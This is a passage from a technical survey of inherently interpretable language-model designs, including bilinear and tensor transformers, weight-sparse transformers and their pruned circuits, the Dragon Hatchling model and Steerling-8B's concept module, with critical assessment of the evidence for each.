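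Pearce and colleagues also tested many features in models with up to 335 million parameters. When a feature was active, two eigenvectors were usually enough to predict its strength with a correlation above 0.75. This result depends on the architecture and also on the sparse autoencoders that supplied the features, which are small networks trained on a finished model's activations to split them into features. When they trained the autoencoder for 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only slightly.

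Eigenvectors can also be polysemantic. Squaring removes the sign, so each eigenvector responds equally to a direction and its opposite. In the one-layer story model, the strongest eigenvector for "swim" responded both to "love to" and to text about putting on clothes, presumably because "swim" can also be the start of "swimsuit".

Pearce and colleagues tested the method more strictly on a small bilinear classifier of handwritten digits. From its weights, they calculated patterns that should make it misread digits. Adding these patterns to the images lowered its accuracy much more than adding scrambled versions did. They had correctly predicted the effect of changing the input, though a one-layer digit classifier is far simpler than a language model.

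Bilinear layers seem to have little effect on how well small language models predict. In a model with about 30 million parameters, SwiGLU reached the bilinear version's loss with 6% less data. With equal training time, the losses were nearly the same (1.336 and 1.337). Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the nonlinear function during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of an unconverted model with the same extra training, and the gap was still shrinking.

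### Tensor transformers

A model with bilinear feed-forward layers still has the softmax in attention, which prevents anyone from writing the whole network as one tensor. A tensor transformer replaces it with the product of two simpler attention patterns:

$$A_{t,t'} = (q_t \cdot k_{t'})\,(q'_t \cdot k'_{t'}).$$

Every step now consists of additions and multiplications. But this makes the attention weights harder to interpret, because they can be negative and no longer add up to one.

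Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear layers with softmax or bilinear attention. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data than the model with SwiGLU and softmax attention to reach a loss of 3.0. Replacing SwiGLU made almost no difference, so nearly all of the increase came from replacing softmax attention.

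The 4% is a rough figure. The models with bilinear attention had 10% more parameters, and Riggs assumed that all models took equally long per step, although the softmax version ran faster because its software was optimised. At the size of GPT-2 small, the tensor versions did much worse. Riggs suspects this is because the training setup was tuned for softmax models of that size, but no experiment has confirmed it. The models also rescaled their queries and keys in a way that a tensor can't express, so the exact description left out a small part of each model. Taking all this into account, Riggs estimates that the efficiency is between 15% worse and 10% better than that of softmax attention.

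### Why the terms multiply with depth

One bilinear layer produces a sum over pairs of inputs. A second layer multiplies two such sums, so its terms contain up to four inputs, and the terms of a third layer contain up to eight. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* that $L$ layers give products of up to $2^L$ inputs. With a vocabulary of 4,096 there are 17 million ordered pairs of tokens, 281 trillion groups of four, and about $8 \times 10^{28}$ groups of eight.

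Bilinear attention makes this worse. It multiplies two patterns together, each the product of a query and a key, and then multiplies the result by a value, so a term can contain five inputs. The feed-forward layer doubles that to ten. Twelve such pairs of layers could produce products of $10^{12}$ inputs, counting repeats. The model can still run because the weights it stores grow only in proportion to the number of layers. The huge products appear when someone tries to write out what those weights do to the input tokens.

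A trained network may not use most of these terms. Dooms and colleagues found that they could remove about 70% of the internal dimensions of a three-layer classifier of house-number photographs without losing accuracy. In the middle layers, about 90% of the tensors' strength lay in terms where one of the two factors was a constant, and such terms are as simple as an ordinary linear layer. The classifier was about two percentage points less accurate than a standard one. They expect deeper models to be harder to interpret.

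Some calculations avoid the expansion. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compare two tensor networks exactly by working through the weights one layer at a time. Their basic measure equals 1 only if the networks compute the same function, up to a positive scaling factor. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier to report a 9 whenever a small black diamond appeared, which it did 96% of the time. The classifier's outputs on normal images barely revealed the change. A version of the measure, computed from the weights alone, showed the change more clearly, and most clearly in the part of the tensor responsible for the digit 9.

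Unlike testing on examples, this doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger. But it needs an earlier version of the model for comparison, and it detects a change without explaining how the new behavior works. The version used in the experiments also weights inputs by a bell-shaped distribution, so in a language model much of the measured difference could come from vectors that no text produces. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues applied it to a language model, but one with only two attention layers. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) ranks interpretability among the least developed uses of tensors, and nobody seems to have interpreted a deep tensor language model from its weights.

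To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", such a model might combine "spins" and "webs" into a direction for "spider" in one layer, then combine that direction with "legs" in a later layer to favour "8". Written out in tokens, this is a term for "legs", "spins" and "webs" together. The term is exact, but it is one of about 69 billion ordered triples and doesn't contain "spider". To find "spider", a researcher has to keep the layers separate and work out what the direction between them represents, as in an ordinary transformer.

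## Weight-sparse transformers and Dragon Hatchling, which treat the network as a sparse graph

Writing out a deep bilinear model as a function of its input tokens produces an enormous number of terms, partly because almost none of its weights are zero. Nearly every number in one layer can affect every number in the next. A model with fewer connections would have fewer terms.

Two designs from 2025 treat the network as a sparse graph in different ways. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers keep most weights at exactly zero, leaving a small, fixed set of connections. Dragon Hatchling, from the company Pathway, lets any two neurons connect, but few neurons are active at any moment. People can draw either model as a graph of neurons, whereas the leaves of a parse tree are input tokens.

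### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. (This is Leo Gao of OpenAI, not the Gao who led the survey of intrinsic designs.) After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero. For example, keeping two of the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 would give 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again, because training still computed an update for it, and a large enough update let it displace another weight. The models started out dense, with nearly all weights nonzero, and became sparser over the first half of training. By the end, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

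The limit also applies to the embeddings, but not to a table with an entry for every pair of tokens in the 2,048-token vocabulary. This table raises or lowers the score of each possible next token according to the current one, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens usually follow which. The table is token-tied and easy to read, but it contains no information about context.

Sparse weights make the individual coordinates of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels, more likely to have meanings of their own. Rotating the stream makes no difference to an ordinary transformer, but in a sparse one it would fill in the zeros of the weight matrices, so the choice of coordinates matters. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, so spreading one concept over many channels would use up weights the model needs elsewhere. The researchers also force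 three quarters of the activations to zero wherever a layer reads, computes or writes.

### Pruning a model down to one behavior

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read at once, so Gao and colleagues look for the part responsible for one behavior. They treat the model as a graph in which each node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or the point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Each edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel forms a graph with three nodes and two edges.

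They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, every node $i$ gets a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes. Its activation $x_i$ becomes

$$\tilde{x}_i = m_i\,x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i,$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average over the training text. A removed node therefore still outputs a number, but always the same one. A search adjusts the switches to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty for every node that stays, and each switch has one setting for all prompts and positions. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. The main measure of interpretability is the number of edges left in the circuit.

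### Closing a quotation mark

The simplest circuit they describe determines whether a Python string ends with a single or a double quotation mark. The tokenizer treats an opening bracket and quotation mark as one token, so `print("hi` and `print('hi` differ only in whether the second token is `("` or `('`.

Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer read the embedding of that token. One is positive for both kinds of opening quote, and the researchers call the channel it writes to a quote detector. The other is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, so its channel records the type of quote. Neither channel matters again until layer 10, where an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The head's query is the same positive number regardless of the last token.

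Suppose the detector is 1 at the opening quote and 0 at "print" and "hi", the type is +1 for a double quote, and the query multiplies the key by 5. The softmax gives the opening quote a weight of about 0.99, so the head writes about +0.99 at the position of "hi", which raises the score of a closing double quote. With a single quote it would write −0.99 and raise the other score. (These values are invented.)

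The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues checked parts of this account in the full model. When they replaced the query with a constant everywhere in the training text, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero, so "constant" describes the query well but not perfectly. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections aren't involved in closing strings. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text.

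### A circuit that predicts mistakes

A second circuit has better support, because the researchers used it to predict errors. It closes a Python list with `]` or, if the list is nested, with `]]`. One channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages that channel over all the tokens so far. A later head produces the double bracket if the average is high enough.

An average is an unreliable count because it also depends on the number of tokens. One opening bracket among 10 tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than the value for the short flat list. If the model works this way, it should close long nested lists with only one bracket, and the unpruned model does make this mistake. Putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list also makes it close the list twice. Dense models of similar ability fail on long lists too.

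The researchers had to merge some apparently redundant parts by hand to get a circuit this simple. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced it without knowing the task. They understood a third circuit only in outline. It tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, using the same two-step lookup as the "a1b2b2a" program. They chose all three tasks because the tasks looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

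### Smaller circuits at a high price

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had on average about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary training text. When Gao and colleagues removed only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that handle blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the more flexible units perform about 60 trillion. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers expect that these sparse networks will never be as efficient as dense ones.

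Making a model sparser without changing its size shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gave smaller circuits and lower loss, presumably because training can place those weights in more positions. But the researchers could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Training for longer lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. If that continues at larger scales, training a model enough to make it useful would also make it harder to interpret.

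### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Since sparse models are unlikely to compete with dense ones, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense model. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate the dense model's activations at each layer into the sparse model's and back. They trained the bridges to let a text pass through the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other and still produce the dense model's predictions.

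In one test, they gave a four-layer dense model code with a double-quoted string. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value for a single quote and translated the change through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit to a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These two hand-picked examples show that the bridge finds directions that influence the dense model, but the dense model may compute quote types differently from the sparse model.

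Circuits in dense and sparse transformers are difficult to compare. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained both kinds of model to write steps of short logical proofs. The ten most important attention heads in a dense model overlapped heavily with those in a model with 75% of its weights at zero. But many heads had equal scores, and the ranking used a fixed rule to break ties. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low throughout and sometimes close to chance.

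### Circuits that the model may not use

In early 2026, a researcher repeated the sparse-training experiments on simple English stories. For two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model, this time counted in nodes. For the third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but further experiments suggested that pruning can produce a circuit that does the task differently from the original model.

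The clearest warning about pruning is that it can find a circuit for a meaningless task. The original task was to continue a sentence about a named character with "he" or "she". The researcher changed the required answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, a pattern the model had no reason to have learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the original task had about 10 nodes, and that difference is too small to make size a reliable sign of a real mechanism.

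Another circuit left out how the model finds the name. In the full model, an attention head at the last word attends strongly to the name. After pruning, the same head attended equally to every word and produced the right answer only because the values it kept were large at names and tiny elsewhere. Some nodes also changed their function after pruning, including one that was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the circuit.

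The researcher then tested whether circuits fail where the model fails. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged…", the next word should be "him", to match Leo. If the two characters always have different genders, a circuit can get the same answer with a shortcut, choosing the opposite of Mia's gender. The full model usually got the pronoun right even when both names had the same gender, giving it an average probability of 81%. The researcher pruned the model 100 times on mixed-gender pairs alone, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability for same-gender pairs, so they must have used the shortcut.

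Part of the explanation is the rescaling step, which ordinary diagrams leave out. If the stream has length 100 and a component of 10 towards "she", rescaling it to length 1 turns that component into 0.1. If pruning leaves a stream of length 4 with a component of 2 towards "she", rescaling turns that component into 0.5. The circuit contributes less than the full model did before rescaling but has a larger effect on the prediction. When the researcher held the rescaling factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. This made them generalise better in one model and worse in another.

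Unlike the original, the replication set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, because this gave smaller circuits. The researcher later judged that averages might have been more faithful, though using them took about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The results also concern the pruning method and don't show whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand.

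Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits are not fully faithful. A stricter test would replace a removed node's activation with values it takes on other texts, and their circuits did much worse on this test in early trials. They argued that using averages was more likely to understate a model's interpretability than to overstate it. The nonsense task is evidence against that argument, though the use of zeros weakens it.

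Another researcher, replying to the replication, reported similar trouble with a different method. A search that can choose among enough nodes can find removals whose side effects cancel, so it can get almost any result from a small set. The proposed remedy is to remove random or deliberately damaging subsets of the nodes outside the circuit and require the circuit to keep working each time.

These objections apply less to the bracket circuit, which predicted mistakes that the full model makes. A circuit that was only an artifact of pruning would be unlikely to do that. The sixteenfold difference is more open to doubt because it depends entirely on pruning, and nobody seems to have remeasured it with a stricter method.

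### Removing weights after training

Counting edges can also be misleading, because a sparse model has few edges everywhere. Zhang (2026) shows this in *Sparse but Not Simpler* using vision transformers, which classify images. Zhang took models that others had trained in the usual way, deleted 70% or 90% of their weights, and retrained them to recover accuracy. For each of 100 kinds of object, Zhang then used a search to find a circuit that reproduced the model's decision about whether the object was present.

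When 70% of the weights were pruned, the circuits contained about a third as many weights as the dense model's, and when 90% were pruned, about a ninth. The pruned models' circuits used slightly more nodes, averaging 15.6 to 15.9% of all nodes compared with 15.0% for the dense model's. Pruned models also had more distinct clusters of weights, but this didn't make the decisions simpler.

Zhang guarded against the main faults found in the replication by limiting the rescaling effect and comparing only circuits that matched their models equally well. The dense circuits also passed an independent check, in which Zhang deleted 70% of a model's weights without retraining it, then restored only the deleted weights inside one object's circuit. This reversed 93% of the damage to the model's predictions for that object, compared with at most 42% when Zhang restored the same number of weights elsewhere.

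These results are compatible with those for language models, since Zhang removed weights from a model that was already trained, while Gao and colleagues trained with few weights from the start. Zhang suspects that only sparse training changes how a model organises its computation, but hasn't tested this in vision. Zhang also cites Yan and colleagues, who rewrote the weights of existing language models as products of sparse matrices and found smaller circuits.

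For language models, the replication's node counts suggest that sparse training does more than reduce the number of edges. But the replication compared those counts without limiting the rescaling effect, and Zhang found that without this limit, pruned models' circuits can look smaller than dense models' circuits.

### Describing one weight at a time

Circuits depend on a choice of task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) avoids this choice by examining when a single weight matters across the whole range of text a model was trained on.

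They set one weight to zero and find the positions where the model's predictions change most. A language model looks at these passages and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what the positions have in common. To test a function $f$, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where $f$ applies. If $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight gone and $L_f$ the loss in this test, then

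$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

A recovery of 1 means that the weight matters only where the function $f$ applies. A second test keeps the weight only where $f$ does *not* apply, which should recover almost nothing. The function passes if recovery is at least 0.75 in the first test and at most 0.25 in the second. It must also apply to no more than half of all positions, since a function that always applies would otherwise score perfectly. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". Recovery was 1 in the first test and 0 in the second.

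The table shows the share of sampled nonzero feed-forward weights that had a passing description. To count as robust, a description had to pass reliably on average over ten more pieces of text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (code) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Replication's sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
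| Replication's dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which share a design and training text. The share of weights with robust descriptions is about six times as high in the sparse one. Part of the difference probably comes from the method. A dense model spreads its computation across many more weights, so removing one changes little, and small effects are hard to describe reliably. About a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models had robust descriptions. The abstract gives the share of interpretable weights as 12 to 31%, which matches none of the columns. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the models.

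Most nonzero weights have no robust description even in the best case. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that most parameters in these models have an explanation if zeros are counted, but zero weights don't need one. Their descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

Most of the functions check a single token, but this isn't always enough. One weight in the quote-closing circuit keeps the model from closing a string too early. The best function that used only the current token scored −0.98 for this weight, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. A function that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. A weight whose effect depended on something further back would count as uninterpretable in this study, even if the effect was simple.

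### Dragon Hatchling

In a weight-sparse transformer, the connections stay the same while the model reads. Some of the connections in Dragon Hatchling change with every token. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe a model in which $n$ neurons have two kinds of activation, $x$ and $y$, neither of which can be negative. Leaving out rescaling, position and the gradual fading of old information, each layer computes

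$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + (G_x\,y_{\ell-1})^+, \qquad y_\ell = (G_y\,\sigma_\ell\,x_\ell)^+ \odot x_\ell,$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Training sets the connections $G_x$ and $G_y$, which then stay fixed. The connections in $\sigma$, which the researchers call synapses, start at zero for each text. After each token they change by

$$\sigma_{\ell,ij} \leftarrow \sigma_{\ell,ij} + y_{\ell-1,i}\;x_{\ell,j}.$$

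If neuron $i$ has a $y$ of 0.5 and neuron $j$ has an $x$ of 0.8, the connection between them grows by 0.4. Later in the text, when $j$ has an $x$ of 1, the connection adds 0.4 to the signal at $i$, which then passes through $G_y$. If either activation is zero, the connection doesn't change. In trained models only about 5% of the activations in $y$ are above zero, so each token changes at most about 5% of the connections. No training penalty pushes the activations towards zero.

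Adding up the changes shows that this is a form of attention. Before the model reads token $t$, its connections contain the products from all earlier tokens $\tau$, so (dropping the layer numbers)

$$\sigma\,x_t = \sum_{\tau<t} (x_\tau \cdot x_t)\;y_\tau.$$

Each earlier token contributes its $y$, weighted by how closely its $x$ matches the current token's $x$. The vector $x$ is both query and key, and there is no softmax.

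The graph is partly a way of describing the model. A model with 25 million parameters has 32,768 neurons, so the full table $\sigma$ would have over a billion entries per layer. The version that Kosowski and colleagues train doesn't build this table. It stores 256 numbers per neuron in each layer, and every signal between neurons passes through a vector of 256 numbers. To draw the fixed connections as a graph, the researchers multiply the weight matrices and keep the large entries. For one group of 8,192 neurons, this left 46,820 connections out of 67 million. These connections formed clusters, and a few neurons had far more of them than most. But the model also uses the weaker connections that the graph omits.

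### Synapses for currencies and countries

Kosowski and colleagues looked for meaningful synapses in a model trained to translate European Parliament proceedings. They searched $\sigma$ for entries that separated sentences about a concept from other sentences. They found one that grows when the text mentions a currency and another that grows when it mentions a country. The currency synapse responds to both "British Pound" and the French "livre sterling", so it doesn't depend on a particular spelling.

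To test it, they had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that mentioned no currency. When each currency sentence was paired with each politics sentence, the currency sentence gave the synapse a higher value in about 95% of pairs. This is good evidence that the synapse tracks currencies in this kind of text, but weaker evidence that it has a single meaning. The comparison sentences covered only one other subject, so the synapse might also respond to prices or trade. The researchers did not change the synapse to see whether the translation changed. They also give only a few examples from a very large table, so it is unclear how many synapses anyone could label.

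Dragon Hatchling seems to lose less performance in exchange for interpretability than weight-sparse transformers do. On translation, a variant with some extra gating matched GPT-style transformers at every size tested, and the researchers report similar results for other language tasks at up to one billion parameters. They compared it with a transformer design from 2019. The constraint is also mild, since it requires activations to be non-negative but doesn't limit what they represent.

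### The comparison with the brain

The rule for changing $\sigma$ resembles Hebbian learning, a 1949 theory that a connection between two brain cells strengthens when one helps to activate the other. Kosowski and colleagues show mathematically that cells which send brief pulses, some exciting their neighbours and others inhibiting them, could carry out their model's steps. They conclude that Hebbian learning is "plausibly needed" for reasoning in the brain, and list this among their empirical findings.

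The experiments in "The Dragon Hatchling" involve only language models. They show that a network built on this rule can translate about as well as a transformer, which makes the rule a possible mechanism for language in the brain. They don't show that the brain uses or needs the rule.

Training also adjusts the model's fixed connections by sending error signals back through all the text the model has processed, a method with no accepted counterpart in biology. When the researchers cut off the signals to earlier tokens, the model could still produce language to some extent but could no longer match concepts between languages. Its loss on English text rose from about 0.65 to between 0.75 and 1.05.

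The analogy to the brain doesn't affect whether people can read the model, since the currency synapse would be just as informative without that resemblance.

### From neurons back to words

In a weight-sparse transformer, an edge between two neurons is the same in every text, so by itself it can't show which words led to a prediction. In the quote-closing circuit, a reader can follow the edges back from the closing quote to the head in layer 10, then to the two channels, and then to the neurons that read the embedding of `("`. The attention weights show where that token is in the text. The path is easy to follow because it starts in the first layer, before information from different tokens is mixed, and crosses only one attention head.

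The bracket circuit already makes this harder, because it has a channel that is meaningful but isn't tied to any token. The channel holds an average, which is 0.1 whether there is one opening bracket among 10 tokens or two among 20.

In Dragon Hatchling, the strength of a synapse is a sum with one term for each token read, so a researcher who recorded every change could divide that strength exactly among positions. In "The US Dollar has appreciated with respect to the British Pound", the currency synapse grows after the currency names. But above the first layer, the activations at "Pound" can already depend on "British" and everything before it, so the researcher could tell from the record when the synapse grew but not which words made it grow.

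Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a weight-sparse model might have a channel for "spider", with a few edges from neurons that respond to "spins" and "webs". A reader could then see which neurons identify the animal, but would need the attention weights to see which words the information came from. No published circuit handles a prompt like this one. The published Python circuits choose between two ways of continuing a line of code, and the story circuits choose a pronoun or a punctuation mark.

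## Steerling-8B and prototype models, which predict through named concepts

In most of the designs so far, people have to find out after training what each neuron, sense or channel stands for. Steerling-8B's developers first compiled a list of 33,732 named concepts, covering topics such as state elections and Mediterranean cuisine. They then trained the model, which has eight billion parameters, to recognise these concepts and use them in its predictions.

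The idea comes from the concept bottleneck model, a 2020 classifier design that turns an input into a list of labelled concepts and then predicts the answer from that list alone. No list of named concepts covers everything that helps to predict the next word, so Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, add a larger set of unnamed concepts and a remainder that belongs to no concept. They work at Guide Labs, which markets Steerling-8B through a product called Clarity, and all measurements of the model below are the company's own.

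### From concepts to a score

Steerling-8B inserts a concept module between the last layer of a transformer and the matrix that scores the vocabulary. If $h$ is the final vector at a position, two small networks $f$ and $g$ compute an activation between 0 and 1 for every named and unnamed concept:

$$k = \sigma(f(h)), \qquad u = \sigma(g(h)).$$

Each named concept has a learned vector $K_i$, and each of the 101,196 unnamed ones has a vector $U_j$. These vectors are the same in every text. The module multiplies them by their activations and adds everything up:

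$$\bar h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left of $h$ after subtracting the two sums. In the finished model, only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones count at each position. The score of a token $y$ is the dot product of $\bar h$ with that token's output vector $W_y$, so

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

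A Backpack splits a score in the same way, but among words. Here is an invented split of the score for "flooded" after "The river bank":

| Part | Activation | Concept's score for "flooded" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "River flooding" (named) | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| "Retail banking" (named) | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Remainder | | | 0.7 |
| Total | | | 5.6 |

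None of these parts is tied to a particular token, because the module computes them from a vector that already combines information from the whole context. The table doesn't show whether "river flooding" became active because of "river", "bank" or both.

### Where the names come from

To make the list of concepts, Madsen and colleagues had a language model write about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages of text. They grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then learned to assign these names and labelled all 11 billion passages of the pretraining data.

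The labels fit their passages only loosely. A language model rated how strongly the labelled concepts were present in passages held out from the smaller model's training, and the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 "moderately present". The concept names did better in a small study in which people rated names for 34 concepts. They saw words that were unusually common in passages with a given label and judged how well several names fitted those words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names borrowed from similar concepts. This is good evidence that the names fit the passages, but the study didn't involve Steerling's activations.

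During pretraining, each label applies to a whole passage of roughly 150 tokens. The model's probability that concept $c$ appears somewhere in the passage is

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}),$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens that the model has to fill in. One strong activation is enough to match a label, but so are a hundred activations of 0.03, which give 0.95. This part of the training therefore doesn't require a concept to be active at the words that express it.

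Steerling's concept loss, the average error in these probabilities, is published as 0.002, which is too coarse a figure to show that Steerling recognises concepts. The labelling model assigned only about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each held-out passage, so even a model that ignored the text could have a low loss. If it gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, its loss would be about 0.0022, which also rounds to 0.002.

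The concept vectors provide better evidence. Madsen and colleagues listed the words that each sampled vector promotes most and had a language model rate how well those words matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.73 out of 5 after pretraining and 3.77 after a second training stage. No part of pretraining aimed directly at this match.

The unnamed concepts have no labels, so they have to be interpreted after training, like the features of a sparse autoencoder. Training pushes them to reproduce the part of $h$ that the correct named concepts don't capture, and penalises correlation between the named and unnamed sums. The concepts still overlap, because nearly 135,000 vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions can't all be at right angles, although Madsen and colleagues write that the module "sidesteps superposition by construction" because every concept has its own vector.

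### How much can bypass the names

Substituting the definition of the remainder into the sum gives

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + (h - \hat k - \hat u) = h,$$

where $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ are the named and unnamed sums. When nobody edits the concepts, the module passes on exactly the vector it received. The split of the score would be just as exact if the concept vectors were random, so its exactness is no evidence that the model relies on the concepts.

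*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) makes this easy to see by reducing Steerling to 33 lines of code. One line subtracts the concepts from the vector and the next adds them back, so deleting both would leave the output unchanged. Barbiero calls Steerling a "residual model", meaning that gradients can flow from its output straight back to its first input. He doesn't measure how much of a prediction bypasses the concepts. Barbiero works at IBM Research, and Madsen and colleagues thank him for feedback on their paper.

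The module has more influence during training, which randomly drops part of the remainder, at a rate of 30% by the end, and teaches the unnamed concepts to make the remainder small. This encourages the model to put useful information into the concepts but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute values of the named, unnamed and remainder terms, then calculate what share comes from the first two. In the "flooded" example, that share is (3.4 + 1.5) / (3.4 + 1.5 + 0.7), or 87.5%. Steerling's average is 87.6%, and 89.3% after instruction tuning.

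This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much the named ones contribute. If they had contributed 0.1 to "flooded" and the unnamed ones 4.8, the share would be the same. The paper doesn't report the two separately. Ignoring signs can also hide the importance of the remainder. With contributions of 2 from named concepts, −1.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder, the share is again 87.5%, yet the remainder supplies half of the final score of 1. Guide Labs has released the model, so outsiders could calculate the separate shares of named and unnamed concepts.

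Removing the remainder would close the side channel. Madsen and colleagues tried this with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, but validation loss rose and accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, fell from about 36% to 31%, so they kept the remainder.

Even with no remainder, the concepts would describe only the end of the computation. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a concept about spiders might well be active, since the labels record what a passage is about. But the model has to compute the answer in the 32 layers below the module, which the design does not constrain. The concept could be active whether or not those layers used "spider" to reach "8".

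### Concept leakage

A concept's activation can also carry information that its name doesn't cover, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose "river flooding" is 0.90 in texts about the past and 0.92 in texts about the present. A person would read both as "strongly present", but the scoring matrix can use the difference to choose between "flooded" and "floods". The contributions still add up correctly, but the name describes only part of the information the model uses. In the paper's example, an activation labelled "sports" also carries information about gender.

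Madsen and colleagues credit Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) with describing leakage in concept bottleneck models. Leakage arises when the loss for the final prediction can adjust the concept activations, because training then favors adding any information that improves the prediction. The 2020 design avoids this by training the concept detector separately and training the rest of the model on the correct concepts. A language model trained only this way would be unprepared for use, when the correct concepts are not available. Steerling therefore uses the correct named concepts all the time at first and half the time later in pretraining, and relies entirely on its own predicted concepts by the end of the second stage.

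A smaller experiment suggests that the schedule matters. When the share of correct concepts fell to zero during pretraining, the match between concept vectors and their names stopped improving at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the share stayed at one half. Validation loss and benchmark scores hardly changed. These results would be expected if the prediction loss pulls concepts away from their names, though the test measures which words a vector promotes, not what information its activation carries. In Steerling itself, the match persisted after the correct concepts were finally withdrawn.

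None of the reported measures tests for leakage directly. Leaked information counts as a success in the 87.6% figure, since it reaches the output through a concept. A better test would round every named activation to 0 or 1, hold the remainder fixed and measure how much worse the predictions became. Leakage also complicates the case for closing the side channel, because information that can't pass through the remainder has to pass through the concepts instead.

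### A trained state for "no information here"

Concepts don't show which words in the prompt mattered. A natural way to find out is to remove a word and measure the change in the score:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$. The difficulty is deciding what to put in the gap. An ordinary language model has never processed a text with a vector of zeros in place of "river", so its response may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the importance of the word.

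This is the main reason Steerling is a diffusion language model. During training, a mask token replaces a random selection of tokens, and the model learns to fill them in. The model comes to treat the mask as a sign that nothing is known about a position. Diffusion also lets the model work on several tokens together, which suits concepts that span a phrase.

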